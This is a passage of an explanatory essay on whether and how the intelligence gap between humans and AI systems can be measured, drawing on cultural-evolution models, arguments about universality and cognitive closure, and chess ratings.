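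Tasmania is a longer and more controversial example. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, notes that rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these, plus hundreds of specialised tools, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Archaeologists have found bone tools on Tasmania that are at least 18,000 years old, but none from the last 3,000 years or so.

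Henrich explains the losses by the number of people who could learn from each other. In his model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, and a few do better by luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. A larger group is likelier to contain somebody who improves on the original. For a skill with α seven times as large as β, the break-even point is about 620 learners, and for a harder skill with a ratio of eight it is about 1,670. Henrich put the pool of learners on Tasmania at roughly 800. With these illustrative ratios, the Tasmanians would have gone on improving the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one. This fits his evidence that their stone tools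 became somewhat better while their bone tools disappeared.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the model. They point out that the link between population size and skill disappears if people copy only their parents or copy whatever is most common, and field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had considered this objection and calculated that if learners mostly copy their parents and only occasionally the best person, change is slower but the break-even point stays the same. So it matters a good deal whether people also seek out the most skilled person, and Vaesen and colleagues found no good evidence that ancient populations generally did. They add that a group losing its experts could simply practise more, and that the model's predictions conflict with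 the archaeological and ethnographic record. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to Henrich, another critic also complains of an "obvious contradiction" with data from hunter-gatherers.

The Tasmanian record is in dispute. Fish bones disappear from it about 3,800 years ago, which Henrich took as a sign that people had stopped fishing, but one archaeologist has suggested that the older bones came from the stomachs of seals. Others think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in their climate. Henrich answers them fairly well by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, where people in similar or harsher conditions hunted similar animals with bows, nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps.

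I would not rely much on his explanation, but the case is instructive even if he is wrong about the cause. Everyone in this dispute assumes that the Tasmanians had the same kind of brain as their neighbours, whose toolkit was many times larger. Europeans once thought that the Tasmanians and the Fuegians represented a primitive state of humanity. They made the serious mistake of judging the quality of people's minds by how much knowledge those people had stored.

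### More capacity across the board

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that human brains process more information of every kind, a plainer difference that they think the cultural account overlooks. They use "capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. If they are right, people are better at learning from others, at grammar and at toolmaking because all three require a mind to hold many things at once.

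On their account, a modest increase in capacity could produce an ability that looks entirely new. Someone who can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB in mind sees AB or ABA, neither of which contains the repeated pair. Someone who can hold four can find the rule and continue the sequence indefinitely. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also have four parts. Children usually begin to handle rules of this size after the age of three. Apes mostly don't, although chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" do better.

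Tests with no social content can help separate the two accounts, since a special talent for learning from others should give people no advantage in them. People still outperform the apes and monkeys tested. In one five-hour experiment, people learned more than 2,500 pictures, while baboons in a comparable study took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. In the card game where players turn over pairs to find a match, people can keep track of 12 cards, while chimpanzees and macaques struggle even with fewer than four. People also learn arbitrary rules in far fewer attempts. These results are good evidence that the human advantage is not purely social. They are weaker as a measure of bare brainpower, because the people could use words and memory tricks learned from their culture.

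Another approach is to raise an ape in human culture. Researchers brought up a bonobo and a child with similar exposure to language, using a keyboard of symbols from the age of about three months. Over nine months of testing that began when they were two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood more than he could produce, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the reverse, but he had trouble when a request named two objects at once. Access to stored human knowledge was clearly not enough for him. Cantlon and Piantadosi blame his memory, which fits his mistakes, but Tomasello could reply that he lacked a human talent for communication.

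Herrmann and colleagues' results count against a simple version of the capacity account, in which humans lead equally at everything from birth. They count less against Cantlon and Piantadosi, who expect the lead to vary with how much information a task involves and to widen as children grow. The two sides disagree more about the kind of mental difference than about its size. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human information capacity, and that this started a cycle of innovation and learning that snowballed over millions of years. On their account too, most of the gap between ape and human technology came from accumulated knowledge.

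### Why accumulation hides a mental difference

A little arithmetic shows how accumulation can separate achievements from minds. Suppose that each generation of a group invents i new skills and passes on a fraction f of those it already has. Its stock of skills, S, stops growing when the losses equal the inventions, so that (1 − f)S = i, or

S = i/(1 − f)

A skill lasts 1/(1 − f) generations on average, so the final stock of skills is the number invented per generation multiplied by that average. The table shows four groups that start with no skills.

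| Inventions per generation | Fraction kept | Skills after 10 generations | After 100 generations | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 10 | 95 | 1,000 |

Doubling inventiveness only doubles the stock of knowledge, while raising the fraction kept from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten. But the advantage of better retention takes a long time to appear. After ten generations, the inventive group in the second row is ahead of the more retentive groups, though it later falls far behind them. Someone who judged the groups' intelligence by their skills would therefore reach different conclusions at different times.

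The visitor also could not work out from the number of skills a group has how good it is at inventing or keeping them. A group with a hundred skills might invent one per generation and keep 99 per cent, or invent ten and keep 90 per cent. It is also unclear which of the changes in the table are small. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the share of skills kept by a tenth, but it also cuts the share forgotten to a tenth of what it was, and nobody knows how much better a brain has to be to do that. Benchmark scores have the same problem of scale.

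The contrast becomes sharper if old skills lead to new ones. Suppose that every 20 skills also produce one new combination per generation, on top of the single invention from scratch. A group that keeps 90 per cent of its skills then levels off at 20 skills, one that keeps 94 per cent levels off at 100, and one that keeps 96 per cent never levels off. The last two groups might have almost identical minds, yet the ratio between the number of skills in each would grow without limit.

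More elaborate models broadly support the importance of retention. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups for 5,000 events per run. Each event was an invention from scratch, a combination of two existing traits, a modification of one, or a loss. The rate of loss by itself explained 75 per cent of the variation in how cumulative a culture became. Combination explained 30 per cent, and invention from scratch had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, and it became much richer when losses fell from 50 to 40 per cent.

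Some of this follows from how Lewis and Laland set up the simulation. Every event either added or removed a trait, so one would expect a threshold near one half. Groups could invent only ten basic traits from scratch, and never a complex one, which limited how much inventiveness could matter, though doubling the number of basic traits gave similar results. Loss was still the most important factor when they varied the four rates independently. Their most important caveat is that no data exist on how faithfully different species pass on what they know, so nobody can put real values of f for chimpanzees and humans into the formula and calculate how much of the lead it explains.

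Laboratory studies give the general idea some support. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that when people pass paper aeroplanes, baskets or solutions to problems along a chain, they improve them more if they can teach or talk, and if the groups are larger or partly connected. They can also improve a design without understanding why it works. But *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes experiments in which designs improved although people saw only their predecessors' finished products, so teaching can help but is not essential.

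### What remains of the chimpanzee analogy

The usual argument from apes to machines is that humans are vastly smarter than other animals, so the range of possible minds must be wide. It would be a surprising coincidence if humans were at the top of that range, so machines could be vastly smarter than humans. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a LessWrong forum post labeled "free speculation" by its author, questions the first step. Perhaps humans have an inborn capacity for complex language that other species lack, and are otherwise only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Language would then have been a single step that machines can't repeat, and the result might be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

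The figure of one and a half isn't based on any scale, and the evidence for the hypothesis is thin. The author first cites children who grew up among animals, but such stories are unreliable. A better-documented case is Genie, an American girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never properly acquired a first language. The author concedes that she had also suffered severe abuse, so her difficulties can't be attributed to the lack of language alone. Readers of the post also doubted that language is separable from intelligence. One asked whether a monkey that could communicate perfectly but was otherwise unchanged could learn calculus, and the bonobo's progress suggests that it couldn't.

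Even so, the post identifies a real weakness in the argument. Humans have achieved enormously more than apes, but this doesn't show that the difference between their minds was enormous, because a smaller difference followed by a very long accumulation of knowledge could have produced the same lead. Anyone who expects a machine to be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees needs to say whether they mean its mind or everything it could build up over time. Chalmers's definition of AI++, which uses the distance from mouse to human as its measure, has the same ambiguity.

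There may be other reasons to think machines could far exceed people. One reader argued that humans are probably near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilisation, because a species that could have built one earlier would have. That is a fair reason to expect room above the human level, but it doesn't show how much. The reader also argued that if humans owe their lead to passing on knowledge, machines should have a larger lead, because they can pass it on far better. A developer can copy a trained AI system exactly, while a teacher needs years to bring a student up to her own level and often fails.

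Some writers hold that accumulating knowledge can transform the world only once, because a species that can accumulate even a little soon leaves behind all those that can't, while one that merely accumulates faster than its rivals gains far less. The arithmetic supports this only in part. Raising the fraction of knowledge each generation keeps from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the final stock by ten again, so a second leap is possible in principle. But with human generations of 25 years, the group would need about 17,000 years to get halfway to its new level, and after 100 generations it would be only about 50 per cent ahead of a group that keeps 0.99. Machine generations could be much shorter. Once copying is nearly perfect, further gains have to come from faster or better invention, where the quality of the machine's mind would matter more than it did for early humans.

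The post's author accepted most of the points about copying, but thought the source of a machine's advantage would still matter. A critic answered that a group of machines collectively far smarter than people is about as hard to supervise as a single brilliant one. The author agreed that this was roughly true of copies left to interact freely for a long time, but said people could prevent this and still get useful work out of them. The exchange suggests that anyone estimating a capability gap would be wrong to test one copy and assume the result also holds for a thousand copies that have worked together for a year.

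### Machines that inherit the human record

Comparing people with AI differs from comparing people with apes because AI starts with stored human knowledge. Developers train large language models on a vast amount of human writing, and before this training the models can do nothing useful. An AI model therefore has no obvious counterpart to a person without culture, and comparing an untrained network with a newborn baby would reveal little about either. A model without internet access still has much of the knowledge it absorbed in training, so a person who sits a closed-book exam against it is at a disadvantage that may have little to do with reasoning.

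Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues go further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), calling it a fundamental misconception to treat large models mainly as intelligent agents. They see the models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make the same case in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making. If this view is right, asking how much smarter a model is than a person is like asking how much smarter a library is than its readers.

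This argument is a useful corrective to the habit of crediting a model with everything it can recite, but it is harder to maintain for results that nobody had written down, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026. Farrell and colleagues might reply that the proof drew on more than 150 years of human mathematics. It surely did, but so does the work of every human mathematician. Lewis and Laland's simulation suggests that human progress depends more on combining old ideas than on inventing from scratch. If combining old ideas counts as intelligence in people, it is hard to see why it shouldn't in a machine.

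Comparing minds together with the stored knowledge each can use is more informative, and for AI it is also more practical. A human expert with a library, software and colleagues can attempt the same problem as an AI system that has access to the same things. Chimpanzees had no access to human knowledge that they could use, so stored knowledge accounts for an unknown share of the human lead over them. Mathematicians could read nearly everything about the Riemann hypothesis that an AI system had learned from. When a machine succeeds where they failed, its lead can't come simply from having more knowledge available. It might still come from remembering more of that knowledge at once, working faster or making more attempts, and only some of these are what people mean by "smarter".

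People's and machines' stores of knowledge may not stay equal. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, but one copy's discoveries reach the others only if it leaves notes or developers train the discoveries into a later version. Either method could spread a new technique among a million copies much faster than people could teach it to each other. As long as the machines publish what they find in a form people can follow, human experts can learn it too, and the gap between the two stores stays small. If the machines began to build mainly on results that no person had read or could understand, people would be in a position more like the chimpanzees', and comparing achievements would again reveal little about the difference between the minds.

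## Whether time and tools can make up for a weaker mind

Even if people and machines can draw on the same stored knowledge, a machine may stay ahead because it thinks faster, remembers more or exists in many copies. Each of these advantages can be measured in natural units. If the gap consisted only of such advantages, people could in principle close it with more time, more paper and more helpers, and they could estimate its size with arithmetic.

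### What speed, memory and copies measure

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Kaj Sotala, 2012) lists the advantages a mind might gain from running on a computer. A mind 10 per cent faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year. Copying a mind also saves the two or three decades a human worker spends growing up and getting an education.

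Extra hardware doesn't always make a mind faster, though. If n processors can share a fraction f of a task, Amdahl's law gives the gain in speed over a single processor:

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine tenths of a task can be split among processors and the last tenth has to be done in sequence, a thousand processors finish it only 9.9 times as fast as one. No number of processors could finish it more than ten times as fast. A thousand copies of a mind are therefore not the same as one mind running a thousand times faster. As Sotala notes, the copies may still help by tackling a larger problem in the same time.

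Even a real difference in speed doesn't show how many times smarter one mind is than another. Sotala's later paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) compares the Go-playing program AlphaGo with Lee Sedol, the champion it beat. AlphaGo had trained for perhaps a year and Lee had been a professional since 1995, which suggests that AlphaGo learned about twenty times faster. But in that year it went through far more games than Lee could play in a lifetime, so it learned much less from each one. In a revised version of the paper, Sotala treats capability as the skill of working out, from small amounts of data, which actions best serve one's goals. By that standard, Lee was the better learner of Go.

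A huge advantage in one quantity may also bring only a small advantage in the quantity people care about. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If the errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only ten days. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits like this, but he sees no reason to think that people are already close to them. In a forecasting tournament he describes, the best volunteers predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

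Memory is the hardest of these advantages to compare. Human working memory, which is what a person can keep in mind at once, holds no more than four or five chunks of information, according to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less skilled experts could name only two of these factors and didn't simulate anything.

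*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* warns against equating working memory with a computer's memory chips. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables, but that doesn't mean a machine's working memory could be thousands of times larger than a person's. Someone who simulated a human brain on a computer couldn't enlarge the simulated brain's working memory just by adding chips. Some people may have better working memories partly because they are better at telling relevant from irrelevant information, which is a skill rather than an amount of storage.

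### The argument for universality

Universality is the claim that a mind past some threshold can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. Its best-known advocate is the physicist David Deutsch, who argues for it in *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to The Deep Dish's *Book review the beginning of infinity*, he holds that a mind either can create explanations or can't, and that one that can has no limit to what it can explain. The blog Psybertron quotes him as calling the idea of "beings that are to us as we are to animals" a belief in the supernatural. If he is right, Chalmers's AI++, a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, could not exist.

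A pseudonymous writer, DragonGod, sets out a similar argument in the LessWrong post *Why do people think humans are stupid?* It has three premises:

1. Human thought is general. People can learn language, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and with these they can learn to carry out any computation.
2. If no human can fully grasp a concept, that is because it is too large for human working memory or would take too long to work through.
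3. Pen and paper, computers and other aids can make up for a lack of memory and time.

DragonGod concludes that if no human could ever grasp a concept, probably no other mind could either. A superintelligence might think much faster and have a better memory, but it would differ from people only in degree.

The model for this argument comes from computer science. Some simple machines have a fixed number of internal states, so they can't check, for example, whether the brackets match in an expression of any length. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can do this and can also imitate any other computer. A faster computer would finish sooner but couldn't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. DragonGod believes that a similar jump happened somewhere between honeybees and humans, after which "there's nowhere higher to jump to". One common objection is that an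 ant's brain may also be a universal computer. DragonGod answers that people came up with the idea of universal computation and can learn to use their brains that way, but nobody can teach an ant to do so.

One reader of the post asked whether the claim was true of people with IQs of 70, 80 and 90, and where exactly the threshold was. If the threshold is blurred, the reader argued, some hypothetical mind might be more universal than the smartest human. I don't think this follows. Children learn to read gradually, but a fluent reader can read any sentence in the language, and nobody can do better than that. Another reader pointed out that a system can be universal in one respect and limited in others. For example, a notation that can express every whole number may have no way of writing a fraction.

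A more serious problem is that real minds are finite. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Written notes help only partly, because a person still has to read them back a few chunks at a time. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's ABAB example, someone who can hold only three letters in mind could write down the whole sequence and still never see the repeated pair.

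The argument also moves too quickly from computing something to understanding it. With enough paper, a patient clerk could carry out by hand every step of a program that proves a theorem and still have no idea why the theorem is true. The theory of computation supports the claim that people could do the clerk's work, but it doesn't show that they could understand the result, which is what universality is supposed to guarantee.

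### Truths that might be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Closure depends on the mind as well as the theory, so a theory that is closed to dogs may be easy for people. McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks there is a perfectly natural explanation of how the brain produces it, but that human minds can't form the concept they would need. If he is right, extra time is useless, because a person who thought about the problem for a million years would still lack that concept. Deutsch disagrees about this very case. When asked about consciousness, he replied that nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*

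Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science* that McGinn and others who share his view treat two different limits as one. People might be unable to produce a correct theory of some part of the world, or they might produce one and be unable to grasp it intuitively. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, the way most people can picture a cube, but mathematicians can describe it exactly and count its corners, edges and faces. Similarly, physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, though even they find it hard to make sense of the theory. McGinn's evidence is largely that consciousness is bewildering, but theories that turned out to be correct have often been bewildering too.

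Boudry and colleagues also object that McGinn considers only a single, unaided brain. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans could never understand curved space, because evolution had not prepared them for it. Human brains have changed little since then, but people have come to understand curved space with the help of mathematics, instruments and collaboration. Boudry and colleagues expect each advance to take more effort than the last, rather than progress to stop abruptly at some limit. They argue that anyone who calls a problem permanently insoluble has to show that no combination of aids, including those not yet invented, could bring people closer to solving it.

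This is a good answer to anyone who is certain that a particular problem is beyond human understanding. It is weaker evidence that no problem is, because the history of science records what people managed to understand. One reader of DragonGod's post quoted the claim that humans can grasp anything, attributed it to "a human", and asked what a human would observe if it were false. The question is fair, because people might never notice the ideas they couldn't form. A weaker mind could also fall behind on problems it can eventually solve, because a stronger one might solve them in an afternoon.

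Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of the mind rather than just an aid to it. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a shape on the screen and find out whether it will fit. Choosing and pressing the button to turn it through 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers argue that if people would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, they should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

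Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. They say that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as Inga did. They count the notebook's contents as his beliefs mainly because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that human memory, unlike a notebook, reconstructs and regulates what a person knows.

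If Clark and Chalmers are right, anyone comparing a person with a machine should count the person's notebooks and computers as part of the person's mind. That would make people more capable than they seem without their tools, but the same rule would apply to the machine and its databases. Their conditions are also more about belief than understanding. If someone carried a very capable AI adviser everywhere and trusted it automatically, the adviser might work much like Otto's notebook, and its conclusions might count as the person's own beliefs. The person still might not be able to explain any of them or tell how much smarter the adviser was.

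### What is possible and what is feasible

Even if universality is true and people could eventually understand everything a superintelligence could, they might need far more time than they will ever have. DragonGod points out that many useful kinds of thinking involve searching through possibilities, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the search. DragonGod takes this as a reason to doubt that extra speed or memory would help a superintelligence very much, but the same exponential growth also limits how much extra time can help people.

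Suppose a problem takes ten steps to solve, with no sign until the end of whether any step was right. A mind that can narrow each step to 3 plausible options has 3¹⁰ paths to try, or about 59,000. A mind that has to consider 30 options at each step has 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, ten billion times as many. The table shows how long it would take to try every path at one per second.

| | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
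|---|---|---|
| One mind, 3 options per step | 16 hours | 110 years |
| One mind, 30 options per step | 19 million years | 10²² years |
| Eight billion minds, 30 options per step | 21 hours | 1.4 trillion years |

The weaker mind can solve both problems in principle, so a believer in universality would say that it differs from the stronger one only in degree. In practice it can't solve either alone. Eight billion people who divided the work perfectly would finish the ten-step problem in less than a day, and a computer that tried a billion paths per second would finish it in a week. But the twenty-step problem would take the same eight billion people about a hundred times the age of the universe, and the computer wouldn't be much use either. Tools and extra people can therefore make up for a weaker mind completely on one problem and hardly at all on another with twice as many steps.

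It is also unclear how to describe the stronger mind's lead. It needs ten billion times less effort on the ten-step problem and 10²⁰ times less on the twenty-step one, but in the same time it can search only about three times as many steps ahead. Speed has a surprisingly small effect, since a mind that considers 30 options per step and becomes a million times faster can search only about four steps further in the same time.

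The result depends heavily on the assumption that there is no feedback until the end. If each step could be checked before the next, the stronger mind would have to try at most 30 options and the weaker one at most 300, only ten times as many. Much human progress probably depends on finding such intermediate checks. Scientists use experiments for this, and mathematicians use lemmas, which are smaller results they prove on the way to a larger one.

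The weaker mind could also catch up by learning how the stronger one chooses its three options. Better methods can save an enormous amount of effort. In the earlier of his two papers, Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Anyone still using the 1988 algorithms in 2003 would have needed about 43,000 times as much computing power to keep up, but could have closed most of the gap by adopting the new ones.

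Among people, greater ability seems to matter even at the top. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a long-running American study of exceptionally talented young people. Among the most able 1 per cent, 3 per cent of the top quarter later gained tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4 per cent of the bottom quarter. Among the top one in 10,000, 19 per cent had earned patents, compared with 7.5 per cent of the top quarter and 3.8 per cent of the bottom quarter. Encouragement and opportunity may explain some of these differences. But nearly all of these people would presumably count as universal thinkers, and most had access to books and computers. If time and tools made up for differences in ability within a working life, we would expect their results to be closer.

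### Ordinary geniuses and magicians

The mathematician Mark Kac described how such a difference feels to the weaker mind. In his autobiography, *Enigmas of Chance*, he divided geniuses into ordinary ones and magicians. We would equal an ordinary genius if we were many times better than we are, and once we understand what they have done, we feel that we could have done it too. With a magician, we may understand the result completely and still have no idea how anyone thought of it. Kac's example of a magician was the physicist Richard Feynman.

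Kac was an excellent mathematician who knew Feynman's work well, so his report deserves some weight. It could mean that Feynman's mind was different in kind, or only that Feynman had methods other people couldn't see. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, Feynman recalled his reputation for solving integrals that others couldn't. He explained that he had learned an unusual technique from an old calculus book, so his "box of tools" was different from everybody else's. The technique was certainly not the whole of his talent, but it looked like magic until he explained it.

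People can even be mystified by their own methods. Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant who was fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire when he felt something was wrong and ordered his crew out of the house. The floor collapsed as soon as they had left, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he recalled the clues he had used without knowing it: the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and water had had little effect on the fire.

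One way to tell a hidden method from a difference in kind is to see whether other people can learn the method. Physics students routinely use Feynman's diagrams, and Kac himself turned some of Feynman's ideas into rigorous mathematics. But using a magician's old methods is easier than inventing the next one, and Kac thought that magicians seldom had students because nobody could emulate them. His distinction therefore depends on whether a judge can reconstruct how someone reached a result, which is a poor guide to how far ahead that person is. If a machine produced a brilliant result and nobody could see how, it might have concepts that no human could form. Or it might only be better at picking which three of the thirty options to try, which people could perhaps learn from it.

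## Inferring the gap from results, with games as the test case

A judge who can't tell how a stronger mind reached a result can still see the result. Chess and Go are good tests of how much that helps, because their rules are fixed, everyone agrees on who won, and machines have overtaken the best human players, in chess around the turn of the century and in Go in 2016. People have since had years to estimate how far ahead the programs are, and have been able to test some of those estimates.

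### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how he can believe that Garry Kasparov is better at chess than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G, when he plays too badly to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would name whatever looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. For Yudkowsky, believing that Kasparov is better means expecting him to win the game. The more probable he thinks that result is, as against a draw or a win for Mr. G, the better he thinks Kasparov is. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city, when he can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving.

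*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, turns the first half of this into a general rule named after Vernor Vinge. In any field too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. The rule doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because most adults already know the best moves and no mind could find better ones.

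A strong player's moves are unpredictable in a different way from the rolls of a die. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. You are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you should expect much better results against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, Deep Blue has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* described this mixture of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes a day before the Kasparov essay. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the unpredictability of smarter systems as a formal limit on what AI safety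 research can achieve.

The principle gives very little information about the size of a gap. A beginner can't predict the moves of a decent club player either, so failing to predict an opponent is compatible with a small gap or an enormous one. Yudkowsky can't tell Kasparov's moves from Mr. G's, so his confidence in Kasparov has to come from Kasparov's record of beating other grandmasters, as one reader of the essay pointed out.

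The same reader objected that a thermostat also fits the description. If it is set to 20 degrees, people can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on. Others mentioned a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but always ends up in the hole, and a later discussion of the essay added a coin, whose individual tosses are unpredictable although about half of a long series will be heads. The pinball and the coin are fairly easy to set aside. If someone blocks the hole, the ball doesn't look for another way in, whereas a driver who meets a closed road looks for another route. The thermostat is a better objection because it does correct for open windows and cold nights. It reaches its goal more reliably than Kasparov reached his, even though it can only switch the heating on and off. A judge therefore has to know how hard a result was to achieve, as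 well as how reliably the mind achieves it.

### Measuring a result in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power*, which Yudkowsky published in the same week, proposes a measure of difficulty. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and count those at least as good, by the mind's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The smaller their share of the total, the more the mind has accomplished:

bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

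An outcome in the best half of possible outcomes scores one bit, and each further halving adds another. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and a one-in-a-trillion outcome scores about 40.

Suppose someone shelves ten books in alphabetical order. Ten books can stand in 3,628,800 orders and only one is alphabetical, so the result scores 21.8 bits. If she swaps two neighbouring books, ten orders are at least as good as hers (the alphabetical one and the nine with one such swap), and the result scores 18.5 bits.

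To do this sum, a judge must already know what the mind wanted. If the owner had arranged her books by date of purchase, a visitor who checked for alphabetical order would probably conclude that she had hardly arranged them at all. Yudkowsky replies that a judge can use some of the evidence to guess the goal and the rest to test the guess, as a visitor might do after noticing that the oldest books were all on the left. The judge must also know how likely each outcome was without the mind's efforts. A judge can fairly treat all orders as equally likely if the books came out of a box in a jumble, but not if the removal men had kept nine of them in order. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, also has to assume a default distribution of outcomes before comparing the measures.

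Yudkowsky's formula measures the result more than the mind that produced it. Sorting a second shelf of books doubles the score to 43.6 bits, though anyone who can sort one shelf needs only patience to sort another. One reader complained that the formula ignores how many attempts the mind needed. Another pointed out that climbing the only hill in a landscape could earn as many bits as finding the highest of many hills, which is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that effort was a separate question and that he was measuring only how small a target the mind had hit. He also conceded that nobody could calculate the number for the vast majority of real problems, and offered it as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

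Another difficulty in chess is that no outcome is better than a win, so Kasparov and Mr. G earn the same number of bits when they beat the same beginner.

### What a chess rating measures

Ratings can separate Kasparov from Mr. G because they use results against many opponents, including each other. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and player A's expected score in a game against player B is

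E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings.

| A's lead in rating points | A's expected score | A's points for each point B scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

Every 400 points multiplies the last column by ten. Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that ratings can therefore be converted into a ratio scale. If a player's strength is defined as 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, doubling it doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a player with zero strength would lose to everybody. Doubling strength takes about 120 rating points. Doubling the rating has no particular meaning because the rating scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for IQ.

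"Twice as strong" has an exact meaning in chess because, as Lewis explains, being good at a game is almost the same thing as being likely to win it. But most work isn't a contest. If one AI model outscored another in 999 coding competitions out of 1,000, its odds of winning would be about a thousand to one, but that wouldn't mean it was a thousand times better at writing software.

The size of a rating lead also depends on how much luck affects the game. The stronger tennis player, for example, wins more reliably than the stronger football team. If the better of two players wins 60 per cent of their games, with no draws, their ratings differ by 70 points. If they instead played matches of 101 games, and only the match results counted, the better player would win about 98 per cent of the matches and lead by nearly 700 points, even though neither player's skill had changed.

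### When one side always wins

Ratings work best when both sides win some of the time. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match in which the grandmaster played 44 fast games against an early version of Leela, an open-source chess program. He won one and drew six, scoring four points to Leela's 40. That ten-to-one ratio corresponds to a lead of 400 rating points for Leela in that match. The estimate is rough, since a match of this length is compatible with a lead of anywhere from about 290 to 640 points.

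If Tang had lost all 44 games, the formula would have given no finite lead, because only an infinite lead gives an expected score of 100 per cent. A judge can still work out the smallest lead that would make an unbroken run of wins reasonably likely. In the table, "reasonably likely" means at least a 5 per cent chance, assuming no draws.

| Games, all won by the same side | Smallest plausible lead |
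|---|---|
| 10 | 183 points |
| 100 | 607 points |
| 1,000 | 1,009 points |
| 10,000 | 1,409 points |

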